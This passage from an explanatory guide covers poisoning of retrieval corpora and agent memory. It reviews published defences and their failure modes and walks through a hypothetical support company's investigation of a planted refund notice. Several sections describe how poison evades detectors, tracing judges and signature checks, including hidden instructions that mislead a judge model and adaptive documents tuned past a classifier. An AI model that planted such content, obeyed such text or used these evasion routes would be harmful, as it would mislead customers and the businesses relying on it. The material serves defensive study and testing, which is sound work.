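TrustRAG held up because its clustering relies on the similarity between PoisonedRAG's five passages. That similarity is also a product of how the attack was built, but it remains when the question is removed. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages from its usual search, it removed 99% of the poison. But with the question present, all five passages were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84 questions. A removal rate doesn't show whether a detector picked out the poisoned passages or discarded everything.

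### Good ranking, bad decisions

AUROC measures only whether poisoned passages score above clean ones. Suppose clean passages score below 0.05, poisoned passages score 0.99, and the threshold is 0.5. If a change in the poison lowers its score to 0.1, the AUROC is still perfect, but the detector now misses every poisoned passage.

Something similar happened on the medical collection, where the planted passages were much shorter than the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym's classifier had separated the two groups perfectly. After they removed the length cue, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its deployed threshold. With a new threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 32.1%. In a variant of the test, a threshold based on the scores of clean passages cut the misses from 98% to 75% and raised the false-positive rate by 1.5 percentage points.

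This failure was avoidable, since a model built from decision trees used the same inputs and missed nothing. However, when Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the length cue, the first classifier's AUROC fell to 0.503, about as good as guessing, and the tree model missed everything too. Changing the threshold cannot fix this. The removals also made the poison a much weaker attack, because the search returned only 18% of it for the target questions.

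The classifier relied on a different cue in each collection. On the financial texts, removing the question raised its miss rate by 42 percentage points, while removing the length cue raised it by one. On the medical texts, removing the question raised the miss rate by one point, while removing the length cue raised it by 98. Researchers who tried only one of these changes could have concluded that their detector was sound.

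Kumar and Sahaym also compared each design's target false-positive rate, called the nominal rate, with the rate they measured on clean retrieved passages.

| Detector | Nominal rate | Average measured rate | Range over the four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% | 0–0.5% |
| RAGuard filter (Cheng) | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5–11.5% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5–15.4% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | None given | 24.4% | 1.4–66.5% |
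| RAGDefender | None given | 5.7% | 2.5–11.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | None given | 42.0% | 18.5–53.2% |
| Duplicate filter | None given | 3.9% | 0–15.0% |
| Trained classifier, 50% cut-off | None given | 2.1% | 0–5.9% |
| Trained classifier, cost-based threshold | None given | 2.6% | 0–7.9% |

At its false-positive rate of 24.4%, TrustRAG's first stage would remove about 12,200 honest passages a day from the support agent's 50,000 slots. DRS had a false-positive rate ten times its nominal rate. The passages used to set its threshold came from only 20 questions, which may not have represented the 40 in the test. DRS had done far worse in an earlier draft, blocking 94.5% of the clean medical passages, because Kumar and Sahaym had fitted it on too few documents, a mistake a company could easily make. They had used 199 documents, although each embedding had 384 dimensions.

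The study is small, with 40 test questions and at most about 34,000 documents per collection. The researchers generated the poison in three collections from published templates and reconstructed most of the defences themselves. They can predict from the cues which collections will make detectors look good, but their predictions for single combinations of collection, attack and detector pointed the wrong way in 40 of 90 cases. They never tested whether the detectors could tell poison from an honest correction.

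A reported attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. *RAGuard*, the defence described earlier, answers the question again with each passage left out in turn, then discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or the model's confidence. No attack succeeded against it, but each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. Zero successes in 33 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, and the attacks succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time without the defence. According to the paper, the method can also flag unusual but legitimate documents, but how often this happens was not measured.

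### Failures that a defence introduces

A defence can also cause wrong answers. To count these, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recorded four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval with the defence off or on. They kept the question, the model and the attacker's chosen answer the same across all four.

An attack counts as prevented if the attacker's answer appears without the defence and disappears with it. A failure counts as introduced if the reverse happens. Under poisoned retrieval, the real benefit is

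net reduction = share prevented − share introduced

A report that counts only prevented attacks leaves out the second term. The two clean conditions show whether the defence itself puts the attacker's answer into replies when the knowledge base contains no poison.

Dahal and Xiong planted PoisonedRAG passages for 100 questions from each of two benchmarks and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, their version of TrustRAG prevented 20 attacks but introduced 20 new failures, so total failures stayed at 60. When no passages were planted, the number of replies containing the attacker's answer rose from 17 to 29 with TrustRAG.

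These counts came from searching each reply for the attacker's answer, which also catches replies that mention the answer to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed cases, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introduced failures. They then had a language model judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer. The table compares both scoring methods on the same replies, with one planted passage and 100 questions per benchmark.

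| Defence | HotpotQA, answer appears | HotpotQA, answer endorsed | Natural Questions, answer appears | Natural Questions, answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG's keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| An instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

The scoring method changes which defence looks best. TrustRAG seemed useless on HotpotQA by the first measure and was clearly the strongest by the second. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence worsened results by both measures.

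The judge gave no firm verdict on roughly 10 replies in each group of 100. When the judge and a human both gave a firm verdict on endorsement, they agreed in 64 of 69 cases. It is less clear whether TrustRAG's answers remained useful, because the judge could not determine whether 147 of the 200 TrustRAG answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct.

Dahal and Xiong also found that an early version of their software had mistakenly saved only the first line of each final reply from the RobustRAG method. Restoring the full replies raised RobustRAG's count on HotpotQA from 23 to 60. They could correct the error without repeating the experiment only because they had kept the raw output.

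### A detector that fails when there is more poison

The same study tested detectors that check the similarity scores of the five retrieved passages and block the answer if the pattern is unusual. Dahal and Xiong set the threshold for one detector, which measures the gap between scores, so that it flagged 1% of 500 clean questions. It also flagged 1% of 200 other clean HotpotQA questions.

The detector caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer when each question had one planted passage. With five planted passages per question, it caught none of 96 such replies, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. This is probably because a single planted passage scores well above the legitimate passages retrieved with it, while five planted passages fill every retrieval slot and score about the same as each other. None of the six detectors in the study caught more than four of the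 96 replies, even at a false-positive rate of 20%.

On Natural Questions, the same detector caught 32 of 64 and then 1 of 92. TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern on HotpotQA. With one planted passage, it did not reduce the number of replies containing the attacker's answer, but with five it reduced the number from 96 to 32. A test that uses only one amount of poison can therefore make either method look good or useless.

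### How honest passages affect the result

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five question sets. They also made two expanded versions of each set, one with five extra correct passages for every target question and one with thirty.

On the original Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions without a defence, on 60–61% with a filter based on either perplexity or embedding-vector length, and on 5% with TrustRAG. Each filter applies one threshold to the whole corpus, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the filters' failure to the variety of the texts, which come from many sources with different normal values. The support agent's manuals, tickets and notes differ at least as much. Separate thresholds for each source would help, provided each source has enough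 clean passages to set one.

The extra correct passages alone were a good defence. Adding five per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding thirty cut it to 3%. But the correct passages resembled each other, so TrustRAG's first-stage filter treated them as a coordinated attack. With five extra passages, the filter's false-positive rate on the PoisonedRAG test rose from 3% to 94%. With thirty, running TrustRAG left the attack's success rate at 3% and lowered the share of correct answers from 89% to 73%.

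These corpora exaggerate the problem, because a language model wrote the extra passages and each began with the target question. But the support company also has near-copies, so a benchmark without them would underestimate its false-positive rate.

### A test on the company's own corpus

None of these studies used a corpus like the support agent's, so the company has to run its own test. The test should use copies of the corpus and the agent's memory, so that nothing from it reaches customers or remains in the agent's notes.

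The staff plant harmless invented statements, called markers, rather than real falsehoods that could hurt someone if they leaked out of the test. A marker might state that a fictional kettle comes with a green returns label. If the agent repeats this, it has retrieved the marker and treated it as true. The staff record every marker's identifier and send some markers through each write path, because an email and a dataset import may go through different checks.

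The markers should not be easier to spot than real poison. Before running the detector, the staff can count how many markers contain the test question word for word and how many are longer or shorter than the middle 90% of clean passages. They should also run two trivial detectors, one that counts words and one that checks for the test question. If either does as well as the real detector, the test is too easy. Some questions should get one marker and others five, since the number of markers per question can reverse the result.

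The clean test data should include legitimate updates as well as ordinary pages. The company can take these updates from its own history, such as shortened returns periods, recalls, corrected manuals and notices that an older rule is out of date. They are hard negatives, the clean items that look most like poisoned ones. Staff need to check them against approval records, because an update that looks legitimate could be poisoned.

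The company then sets the threshold using clean passages that are not in the test, and does not change it afterward. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Items tested | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 200 | 150 | 75% recall |
| Ordinary clean passages | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% false positives |
| Honest updates | 500 | 100 | 20% false positives |

Combining the clean groups would give a false-positive rate of 0.6% and hide the detector's main weakness, its 20% false-positive rate on updated passages. If 500 passages change in a typical week, the staff can expect 100 false alarms from updates alone. Precision in the test is 56%, but only because the staff planted so many markers. If ten passages in a million were poisoned and the false-positive rate were 0.1%, precision would be about 0.7%, and updates would lower it further.

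The sample also limits what the company can conclude. Finding 150 of 200 markers is compatible with a true recall of about 69% to 80%. That range assumes the markers are independent, which copies of one sentence are not. Confirming a false-positive rate as low as 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean passages with no false alarms.

Next, the staff ask the agent the same questions in Dahal and Xiong's four conditions, with and without markers, each with the defence off and on. They save the complete replies, read those that changed, and count the failures prevented and introduced. They should also put a few markers into the normal review queue without warning the reviewers, because a correct alarm is useless if the reviewer dismisses it.

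The last part of the test needs someone who knows how the detector works and tries to beat it. Kumar and Sahaym ran such a test against their own classifier, using a program whose only feedback was whether the classifier had let a document through. The program got 97.7% of its documents past the classifier. Although these documents were tuned to that classifier, they also got past the RAGuard filter 89.7% of the time.

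The support company's tester should be someone who did not build the detector but knows its method and threshold. Kumar and Sahaym count an evasion as successful only if the search still returns the document, its claim is intact and the filter lets it through. The company should apply the same standard and record how many attempts the tester had. A more patient attacker may succeed more often, so the tester's success rate is a minimum estimate of the risk.

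## Telling poisoning from ordinary change after an alarm

One Monday, the support company's detector flags about 50 new passages, as it does most days. Several concern refunds. A reviewer checks recent conversations and finds that the agent has started telling some customers they have 180 days to request a refund, although the rule the reviewer knows is 30. No customer has complained, and probably none will, because the longer period favours them. The new answer may come from an attack or from a policy change the reviewer hasn't heard about.

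### Did the questions or the documents change?

To find out whether the questions or the documents caused the alarm, the company can run last week's questions on today's index and today's questions on last week's index. For comparison, it also runs each week's questions on that week's own index. All four runs use the same model version, prompt and retrieval settings. If the company changed its embedding model in between, it first re-embeds last week's documents with the new one. Otherwise, a change in the software would look like a change in the documents.

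The replay uses copies of the corpus and memory. Staff disconnect the refund tool and turn off memory writing, because the agent could otherwise issue real refunds or save the false rule again. They also need last week's index. Without a saved copy, they can remove everything added to the store since then, but they can't restore edited or deleted passages unless the store keeps old versions.

Suppose the company takes 200 refund questions from each week and counts how many get the answer "180 days".

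| | Last week's index | Today's index |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's 200 questions | 5 | 20 |
| Today's 200 questions | 6 | 23 |

The few cases on last week's index are ordinary mistakes in which the model confuses the refund period with the 180-day warranty on some appliances. Changing the index raises the count from 5 to 20 for the same questions, while changing the questions makes hardly any difference, so the cause is in the documents.

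The two swapped runs could have had three other outcomes. In this table, "more" means more 180-day answers than in last week's log.

| Last week's questions, today's index | Today's questions, last week's index | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | No more | The documents changed. |
| No more | More | The questions changed. The passage was already there, but only the new questions retrieve it. It may be a genuine exception for a new kind of customer, or poison that needed a trigger phrase. |
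| More | More | Either change is enough by itself, or the software changed. If last week's questions now get "180 days" even on last week's index, suspect the software. |
| No more | No more | The answer needs the new questions and the new documents together, as with a trigger phrase and a freshly planted passage. It may also have been chance, or a setting that someone has since changed back. |

Poisoning can produce any of these patterns except a pure software change, and ordinary changes can produce them too. The company can use the comparison to decide where to look next.

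### Allowing for chance

In Ning's test, described earlier, about 11% of answers disagreed between two runs of an unchanged system. A single run can also miss a real effect. If a passage produces the wrong answer 60% of the time, one run misses it 40% of the time, but five runs in a row miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The company therefore runs each question five times on each index and records the most common answer.

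The same 200 questions ran on both indexes, so the company can compare each question's results across the two. McNemar's test is for paired yes-or-no results like these.

| | "180 days" on today's index | Another answer on today's index |
|---|---|---|
| "180 days" on last week's index | 2 | 3 |
| Another answer on last week's index | 18 | 177 |

The test ignores the 179 questions whose result stayed the same. Of the 21 that changed, 18 switched to "180 days" and 3 switched away from it. If the index made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

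p = 2 × [C(21,0) + C(21,1) + C(21,2) + C(21,3)] / 2²¹ = 2 × 1,562 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0015

where C(21, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of 21. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

The company should run this test on last week's questions rather than on the conversations that made the reviewer suspicious. The reviewer picked those conversations because they contained the wrong answer, so some would get a different answer on a second run even if nothing had changed.

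McNemar's test measures whether changes go mostly in one direction, so it can miss changes that cancel out. When Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, 20 new failures offset 20 prevented attacks, and McNemar's test gave p = 1.000.

It also needs several affected questions. Five changes in the same direction give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03, so it will miss an attack on a single question. For one question, the company can compare repeated runs instead. If "180 days" appears in none of ten runs on the old index and nine of ten on the new one, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 8,000 (Fisher's exact test).

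### Removing passages to find the cause

For the 18 questions whose answers switched to "180 days", the company lists the passages retrieved from today's index but not from last week's. Two passages come up repeatedly. One is a notice on the shared drive that the refund period is now 180 days, and the other is a note in the agent's memory with the same figure.

Leong's experiments showed that retrieving passages doesn't prove they caused the answer. To test whether they did, the company removes passages from the prompt and runs the question again.

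Suppose a customer asks whether they can still return a kettle they bought in March. The search finds the official returns page, the notice, the note, an old ticket and the kettle's manual. The company runs each combination 20 times.

| Passages the model receives | Runs that answer "180 days" |
|---|---|
| All five | 18 |
| All except the notice | 17 |
| All except the note | 17 |
| All except the notice and the note | 0 |
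| Only the notice | 20 |
| Only the note | 19 |

If the company had removed one passage at a time, neither the notice nor the note would have seemed to matter much, because either alone is enough to produce the answer. The company has to remove both together to see their effect. Five passages have only 32 combinations, so the company can try them all. With ten passages there would be 1,024, and the company would have to start with groups that share a source, a date or a claim.

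According to its provenance, the note came from a conversation on Friday in which the agent had retrieved the notice. The note therefore repeats the notice's claim and does not independently support it.

When a passage is removed, the search normally fills its slot with the next passage in the ranking. Dahal and Xiong left such slots empty and kept the other passages in order, so that a replacement could not affect the answer. The company should do the same first to find the cause, then repeat the removal with replacements, because the next passage may be another copy of the false rule. Customers would then receive that copy as soon as the first was gone.

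Dahal and Xiong's results suggest that this kind of redundancy is common when an attacker plants several passages. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, the attacker's answer newly appeared for 90 of 100 questions, and it had already appeared without poison for two more. In 91 of these 92 cases, a single planted passage was enough to produce the answer. Removing all the planted passages made the answer disappear for 87 of the 90 questions where it was new. However, the researchers knew which passages to remove, while an investigator has to find them.

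An investigator of agent memory has the same problem with a larger store. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, tested a method that starts from harmful events and scores each memory *m* that the agent had retrieved:

influence(m) = harm in the original run − harm in a replay without m

Here harm is 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. A second score measures how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. The method combines the two scores and deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

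The tests used the MINJA attack on three models and two tasks, answering questions and shopping online. Before any deletion, the attack succeeded 50–83% of the time. Deleting memories by influence score alone reduced this to 28–48%, probably because the remaining poisoned memories could still make the attack succeed. Using both scores reduced it to 0% in five of the six tests and 10% in the other. Deleting the same number of memories by how often the agent retrieved them left the rate at 52–77%, so a high retrieval count was a poor indicator of poisoning.

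The best results depended on giving the influence score 60% of the weight. With the three other weights Tan and colleagues tried, the attack still succeeded 19–43% of the time. A company would not know in advance which weight suits its own memory store.

The method also stopped working when poison made up about a quarter of the memory, with attacks still succeeding 40–87% of the time after the clean-up. At that share, poisoned memories were consistent with each other and no longer looked out of place. A few false notes could be enough to reach that share in a customer's small memory.

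### When an honest passage is part of the cause

Some poison works only when combined with genuine text. Suppose the official returns page ties refunds to a "care period" and a planted passage gives the care period as 180 days. The planted passage never mentions refunds, so a reviewer who searches the corpus for false refund rules will not find it.

Removal tests can reveal that two passages have an effect in combination, but not which of them is poisoned. The company needs four runs, one with both passages, one with each alone, and one with neither, all with the same unrelated passages in the background.

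| Official page | Planted passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 180 days |
| Present | Absent | 30 days |
| Absent | Present | No clear answer |
| Absent | Absent | No clear answer |

Removing either passage makes the false answer disappear. An automatic rule that deletes whatever passage changes the answer could therefore delete the official page.

This kind of attack was uncommon in Dahal and Xiong's tests. They tried it on 311 questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the attacker's answer appeared for 27. Only seven of those answers depended on both the honest and the planted passage, while 17 needed only the planted one. With a different retriever, two answers depended on both passages, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none did. The larger model may have been harder to mislead in this way, but these counts are small, and they did not tune the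 attack to each system.

### Traceback from a reported answer

Traceback methods automate the search for the text that caused a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the top passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one makes the reported answer more likely. It sets aside the passages that do, retrieves more, and repeats this until the top results contain no such passages.

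The researchers tested it on three attacks and three benchmarks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly. A simpler method, asking the model which passages it had used, missed 17–33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own citations.

RAGForensics prompts the judging model to ignore whether the passage and the answer are true. This suits the tests, where the attacker's answers were false and legitimate passages were unlikely to support them. In the refund case, the method would flag the notice whether or not the company had extended the refund period.

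Instructions hidden in a passage can also mislead the judge. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on nine attacks. On Phantom, a trigger-based attack that makes the system refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA.

The later study proposes RAGOrigin, which relies less on a model's judgment. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and has the model answer from successive batches of five passages. It stops when half of the batches tried so far fail to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first batch reproduces it and the second does not, RAGOrigin stops there with ten suspect passages.

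Each suspect *u* then gets a score:

score(u) = [similarity(u) + relevance(u) + influence(u)] / 3

Similarity is how close the embeddings of the passage and the question are. Relevance is how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and influence is how well it can predict the wrong answer. The method puts all three on a common scale and averages them. It then divides the suspect passages into two clusters by score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poison.

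In the main tests, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of clean suspects and missed less than 1% of the poison. Narrowing the search first makes these error rates much more useful than similar rates on a whole corpus. In one test, a perplexity filter flagged nothing and still classified 57% of the suspects correctly, so the other 43% must have been poison. When poison makes up that much of the suspect set, nearly everything RAGOrigin flags is poisoned.

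The search for poisoned passages also has to include ones that the agent didn't use. When the researchers limited it to the top five passages, the method missed up to 80% of the poison in some attacks, probably because of its clustering step. If all five are poisoned, dividing them into two groups labels some of them as clean.

For the same reason, RAGOrigin will normally flag some documents as poisoned even if none are. The company must therefore first establish that the documents caused the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the model the question without any documents. If it produces the same wrong answer, the mistake comes from the model. This test recognised 97% of errors that had occurred without an attack, but it can't show that an outdated page or a genuine notice isn't poison. The support agent's model has never learned the company's refund rule, so it would not answer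 "180 days" without the notice, whether an employee or an attacker wrote the notice.

A poisoned passage can also be mostly genuine. If someone changed one number in a long returns page, the company needs to find that number. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a method that saves the exact prompt during normal use and replays it after a suspicious answer. It hides whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, to narrow down the text whose removal stops the wrong answer. Staff can then look up who edited that text and when.

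Cui and Liu compared the method's selection with the planted text, character by character. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average F1 score was 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. These scores measure the replay less directly than they seem to, because the method often finds the text it reports by searching for the words of the wrong answer, and it keeps the replay's own selection as a separate result. The method may do worse when the planted text never states the answer outright. Cui and Liu also leave to future work the problem of poison that is spread over several passages or mixed with honest evidence.

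They note that several passages can agree with a wrong answer even when only one caused it. In the refund case, a dishwasher's warranty page also contains the words "180 days", and a text search would find that page as easily as the notice.

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter all depend on a person or monitor first noticing a bad answer. Customers who receive an unexpectedly generous refund period are unlikely to report it. An attacker can also report a correct answer as wrong, so that the company traces and deletes the legitimate page behind it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify such reports.

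TRACE, which looks for influential words repeated across passages, does not need a reported answer. But *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* reports that TRACE's false-positive rate rose from 13% on ordinary retrievals to 39% on 17 sets in which several honest passages supported the same answer. Someone still has to check whether the claim the passages share is legitimate.

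### Was the passage entitled to change the answer?

The replay and the removal tests show that the notice changed what customers were told, but an approved policy notice should do that too. To find out whether this notice was approved, the company needs evidence from outside the text.

*MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair, has one category for cases where a low-authority source overrides a higher-authority one, even if the low-authority content is accurate. Another category covers rules that an agent applies outside their scope. For example, a 180-day refund period might be genuine for one recalled dishwasher but wrong for everything else.

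The company starts by checking the record of who created the passage, how it arrived, and who has changed it since. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps these details for every entry, along with how trusted the author was at the time of writing. An investigator can use these records to find everything else the same person added or changed. If the contractor who uploaded the refund notice also edited three warranty pages that afternoon, those pages need checking too.

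The person who owns the refund policy can confirm whether the rule is real. The reviewer should find that person through the staff directory, because a fake notice may name a fake approver. The table compares what the company would expect to find under each of four explanations.

| Evidence | Honest policy update | Stale draft | Promotional content | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Answers change | Answers change | Answers change | Answers change |
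| Source | The official policy folder | A drafts folder, an old backup or a careless import | A marketing page, a supplier's website or a "summarize" link | Any write path, including a staff account |
| Author | The policy owner or a deputy | A real employee who worked on the draft | Marketing staff or an outside business | Unknown, impersonated or apparently legitimate |
| Edit history | An approval, then matching changes to related pages | An old document with a recent copy or move | Dates that match a campaign | A recent change with no approval, or similar text on several paths |
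| Policy owner's reply | "Yes, from this date" | "We considered it but didn't adopt it" | "Only for that offer", or "We never agreed to this" | "I know nothing about it" |
| Other systems | The checkout page and refund software also use 180 days | They still use 30 | They use 180 only for the promoted products, if at all | They still use 30; late refund claims may follow |

The replay row is the same for every explanation, so repeating the experiment can't distinguish between them. The most useful evidence is often in systems that the notice's writer could not change. If the company really adopted a 180-day refund period, its checkout page and refund software should also use it.

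Promotional content may or may not be poisoning. An honest marketing page for one dishwasher is not poisoning just because the agent applies it too widely. But under the definition used here, a business that plants text to make the agent recommend its products is poisoning the corpus, even if it only wants publicity.

Suppose the policy owner says the refund period is still 30 days. The notice came from a contractor's account that had never edited a policy page, and there is no approval. The company now knows the notice is false, but not why it is there.

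### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much each finding should change the company's estimate. It starts with the odds of poison before the alarm and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if poisoned) / P(evidence if clean)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence tells the company nothing about whether the passage is poisoned.

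As in the earlier example, the starting odds are about 1 in 100,000. The detector flags 95% of poisoned passages and 1% of clean ones, so its alarm is worth 95/1 = 95. Suppose that the unusual source is 20 times as common among poisoned passages as among clean ones, and that changing the answers in a replay is 10 times as common. Both of these figures are invented for illustration. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, then before the policy owner replies the odds are

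(1/100,000) × 95 × 20 × 10 = 0.19

probability of poison = 0.19 / (1 + 0.19) ≈ 16%

| Evidence so far | Probability of poison |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| Alarm | 0.09% |
| Alarm and source | 1.9% |
| Alarm, source and replay | 16% |

Even after three findings that each seem to point to poisoning, its probability is only 16%, because poisoning was so rare to begin with. An innocent explanation is still about five times as likely. But 16% is well above the 4.8% threshold from the earlier cost example, so it may be enough to justify withholding the notice for now. The company would need a much higher probability to accuse the contractor.

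The independence assumption may not hold. If the detector already takes the source into account, the alarm and the unusual source are partly the same finding, and multiplying their ratios counts the overlap twice. Similarly, if a changed answer set off the alarm, the replay would mostly repeat that finding. Lowering the replay's ratio from 10 to 1 brings the probability back down to 1.9%.

The replay's ratio also depends on which alternative explanation poisoning is compared with. A ratio of 10 is plausible against clean passages in general, because most of them don't change an important answer. But a legitimate policy update would change the answers as reliably as poison does, so the ratio against that explanation is about 1.

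The policy owner's reply can be more informative than another round of tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the owner would confirm nine in ten of the clean passages that look this suspicious and none of the poisoned ones. A denial is then ten times as likely if the passage is poisoned, so it raises the odds of poisoning tenfold to 1.9, a probability of about 66%. Most of the remaining 34% would be the chance of an honest mistake, such as a stale draft.

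### Cases that stay undecided

The contractor tells the company that the notice came from an old draft and that uploading it was a mistake. The company did discuss a longer refund period in the spring, but nobody kept the draft. The contractor's login came from the usual laptop during working hours. An honest mistake, a deliberate lie or a thief using the contractor's open session could have left these records. The notice is fluent and names a plausible date, and examining its wording or replaying it again would give the same result in all three cases.

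A good record doesn't rule out poisoning either. *SuperLocalMemory* includes a test in which an agent writes normally for a while and then starts adding contradictory entries. The agent's trust score fell by 72%, but only as evidence against it accumulated. A single well-chosen false entry from an account with two years of honest work would provide almost no evidence for lowering such a score.

Evidence from outside the corpus may eventually help. If a group of linked accounts claims refunds on five-month-old laptops soon after the notice appears, somebody probably planned the scheme. If no such claims arrive, the company learns less, because it may have found the notice before anyone could profit from it.

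In other cases, investigators can't even identify a suspect. The company may have deleted the original conversation under its privacy rules, leaving the false rule only in an agent's note. The rule may also have come from a downloaded dataset whose publisher merged text from hundreds of contributors. Sometimes it isn't clear who has authority over the policy. For example, a regional manager may have approved the longer period, while head office says the manager had no right to.

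In such cases, the company should record that the passage was false and that the intent is unknown. Closing the case as a false alarm would add the notice to the clean examples used to set the detector's next threshold. Recording it as an attack would train the detector to treat careless uploads as attacks, and could seriously harm a contractor who had only picked the wrong file.

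## Limiting the harm and removing the poison

Customers keep asking the agent about refunds while the contractor's case is open. The probability of poison is about 66%, so the company removes the notice and the agent's note from search, keeps copies as evidence, and lets the agent fall back on the 30-day page. If the notice turns out to be genuine, the agent will have wrongly refused some customers for a few days, but staff can correct that more easily than they could recover money paid out under a false rule.

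That step came after an alarm. Other measures limit the harm from poison that nobody has noticed yet.

### Holding and signing new documents

The company can quarantine a new passage by storing it but keeping it out of search until someone approves it. Far more passages change each day than staff can read, so it could quarantine only those from unfamiliar sources and those about refunds, bank details or safety. Releasing them automatically after three days would give the detectors more time, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait.

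Quarantine delays legitimate updates. If a recall notice is held over a weekend, the agent keeps giving dangerous advice, so someone has to be on call to approve urgent changes. Quarantining customer uploads is less disruptive, since the agent can use a file at once in the uploader's own conversation and withhold it from everyone else.

Signatures can speed up approval by proving where a document came from. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, adapts a method from software distribution. The system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and the source signs it together with its name and the time. The import software rejects documents without a valid signature. Each source also has a trust level *τ* between 0.1 and 1, which changes the ranking:

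adjusted score = similarity × τ^α

With *α* = 1, a forum post with a similarity of 0.80 and a trust level of 0.3 scores 0.24. An official page with a similarity of 0.60 and a trust level of 0.8 scores 0.48 and ranks above it. But an official page that barely answers the question may also displace a useful repair tip from the forum.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table shows attack success rates.

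| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Insider who adapts to the defence | 11% | 11% | 0% |

Signatures did not protect against insiders, because a signature shows which account submitted a claim, not whether the claim is true. The contractor's notice would have had a valid signature even if a thief had uploaded it from the contractor's open session.

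The content checks flag a new document that covers the same subject as an authoritative one without being nearly identical to it. A legitimate change to the returns policy also fits that description. Patil reports no false positives, but that figure appears to come from tests with ordinary questions, so it is poor evidence of how many genuine updates the checks would delay.

The checks also missed edits to existing documents. When an insider changed a single number in each of 20 stored passages, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The company can pin the hash of every approved page and require new approval after any change, but an insider who can approve their own edits will get past this control. Requiring a second person's approval for policy pages forces an attacker to use two accounts, but it also makes honest corrections wait for two people.

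Patil derives that if a share *p* of the documents is signed, attacks by outsiders should succeed at most (1 − *p*) times as often as without the defence. This limit doesn't follow if the system still accepts unsigned documents, since PoisonedRAG needed only five planted texts per question among millions. Signing 90% of the support agent's corpus would give little protection if the agent still accepted unsigned posts from the forum crawl.

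The design needs little computing. Patil estimates 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, so processing a million documents would take under two hours and use less than 400 megabytes. However, Patil simulated the signatures, and most real documents have none. The design caps trust at 0.5 for sources that the company can verify only by web address.

### Searching by words as well as meaning

Some attacks tune a passage's embedding to match a question without using many of the question's words. A system that also searches for exact words can push such a passage down the ranking. Thornton tested this on the security forum with a score that mixes the two searches:

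score = α × embedding similarity + (1 − α) × word match

Both parts range from 0 to 1. Each attack paired a mostly harmless document that leads towards the subject with one containing the malicious instructions. With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With the combined search, this happened in none of the 50, whether *α* was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

Thornton then tuned the documents for both searches, and both documents appeared in the results in all 25 trials. The paper's headline success rate for these attacks is lower, 20–44%, because it also requires that the documents rarely appear for harmless questions. The rate was highest when word matching had the most weight. On the same measure, the original attack succeeded 6% of the time against embedding search alone. The 6% and 20–44% figures come from collections of different sizes, so they aren't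 strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that combined search stops an attacker who prepares for it.

On a sample of Wikipedia articles, combined search didn't keep out even the original attack documents. It should also do little against PoisonedRAG, whose passages contain the target question word for word. Many companies already use combined search, so they may get the added protection without giving anything up. Thornton did not measure how combined search affects the quality of results.

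### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG generates an answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can change only the answer generated from it. This makes it possible to calculate the worst case, for example when a simple majority vote decides the final answer.

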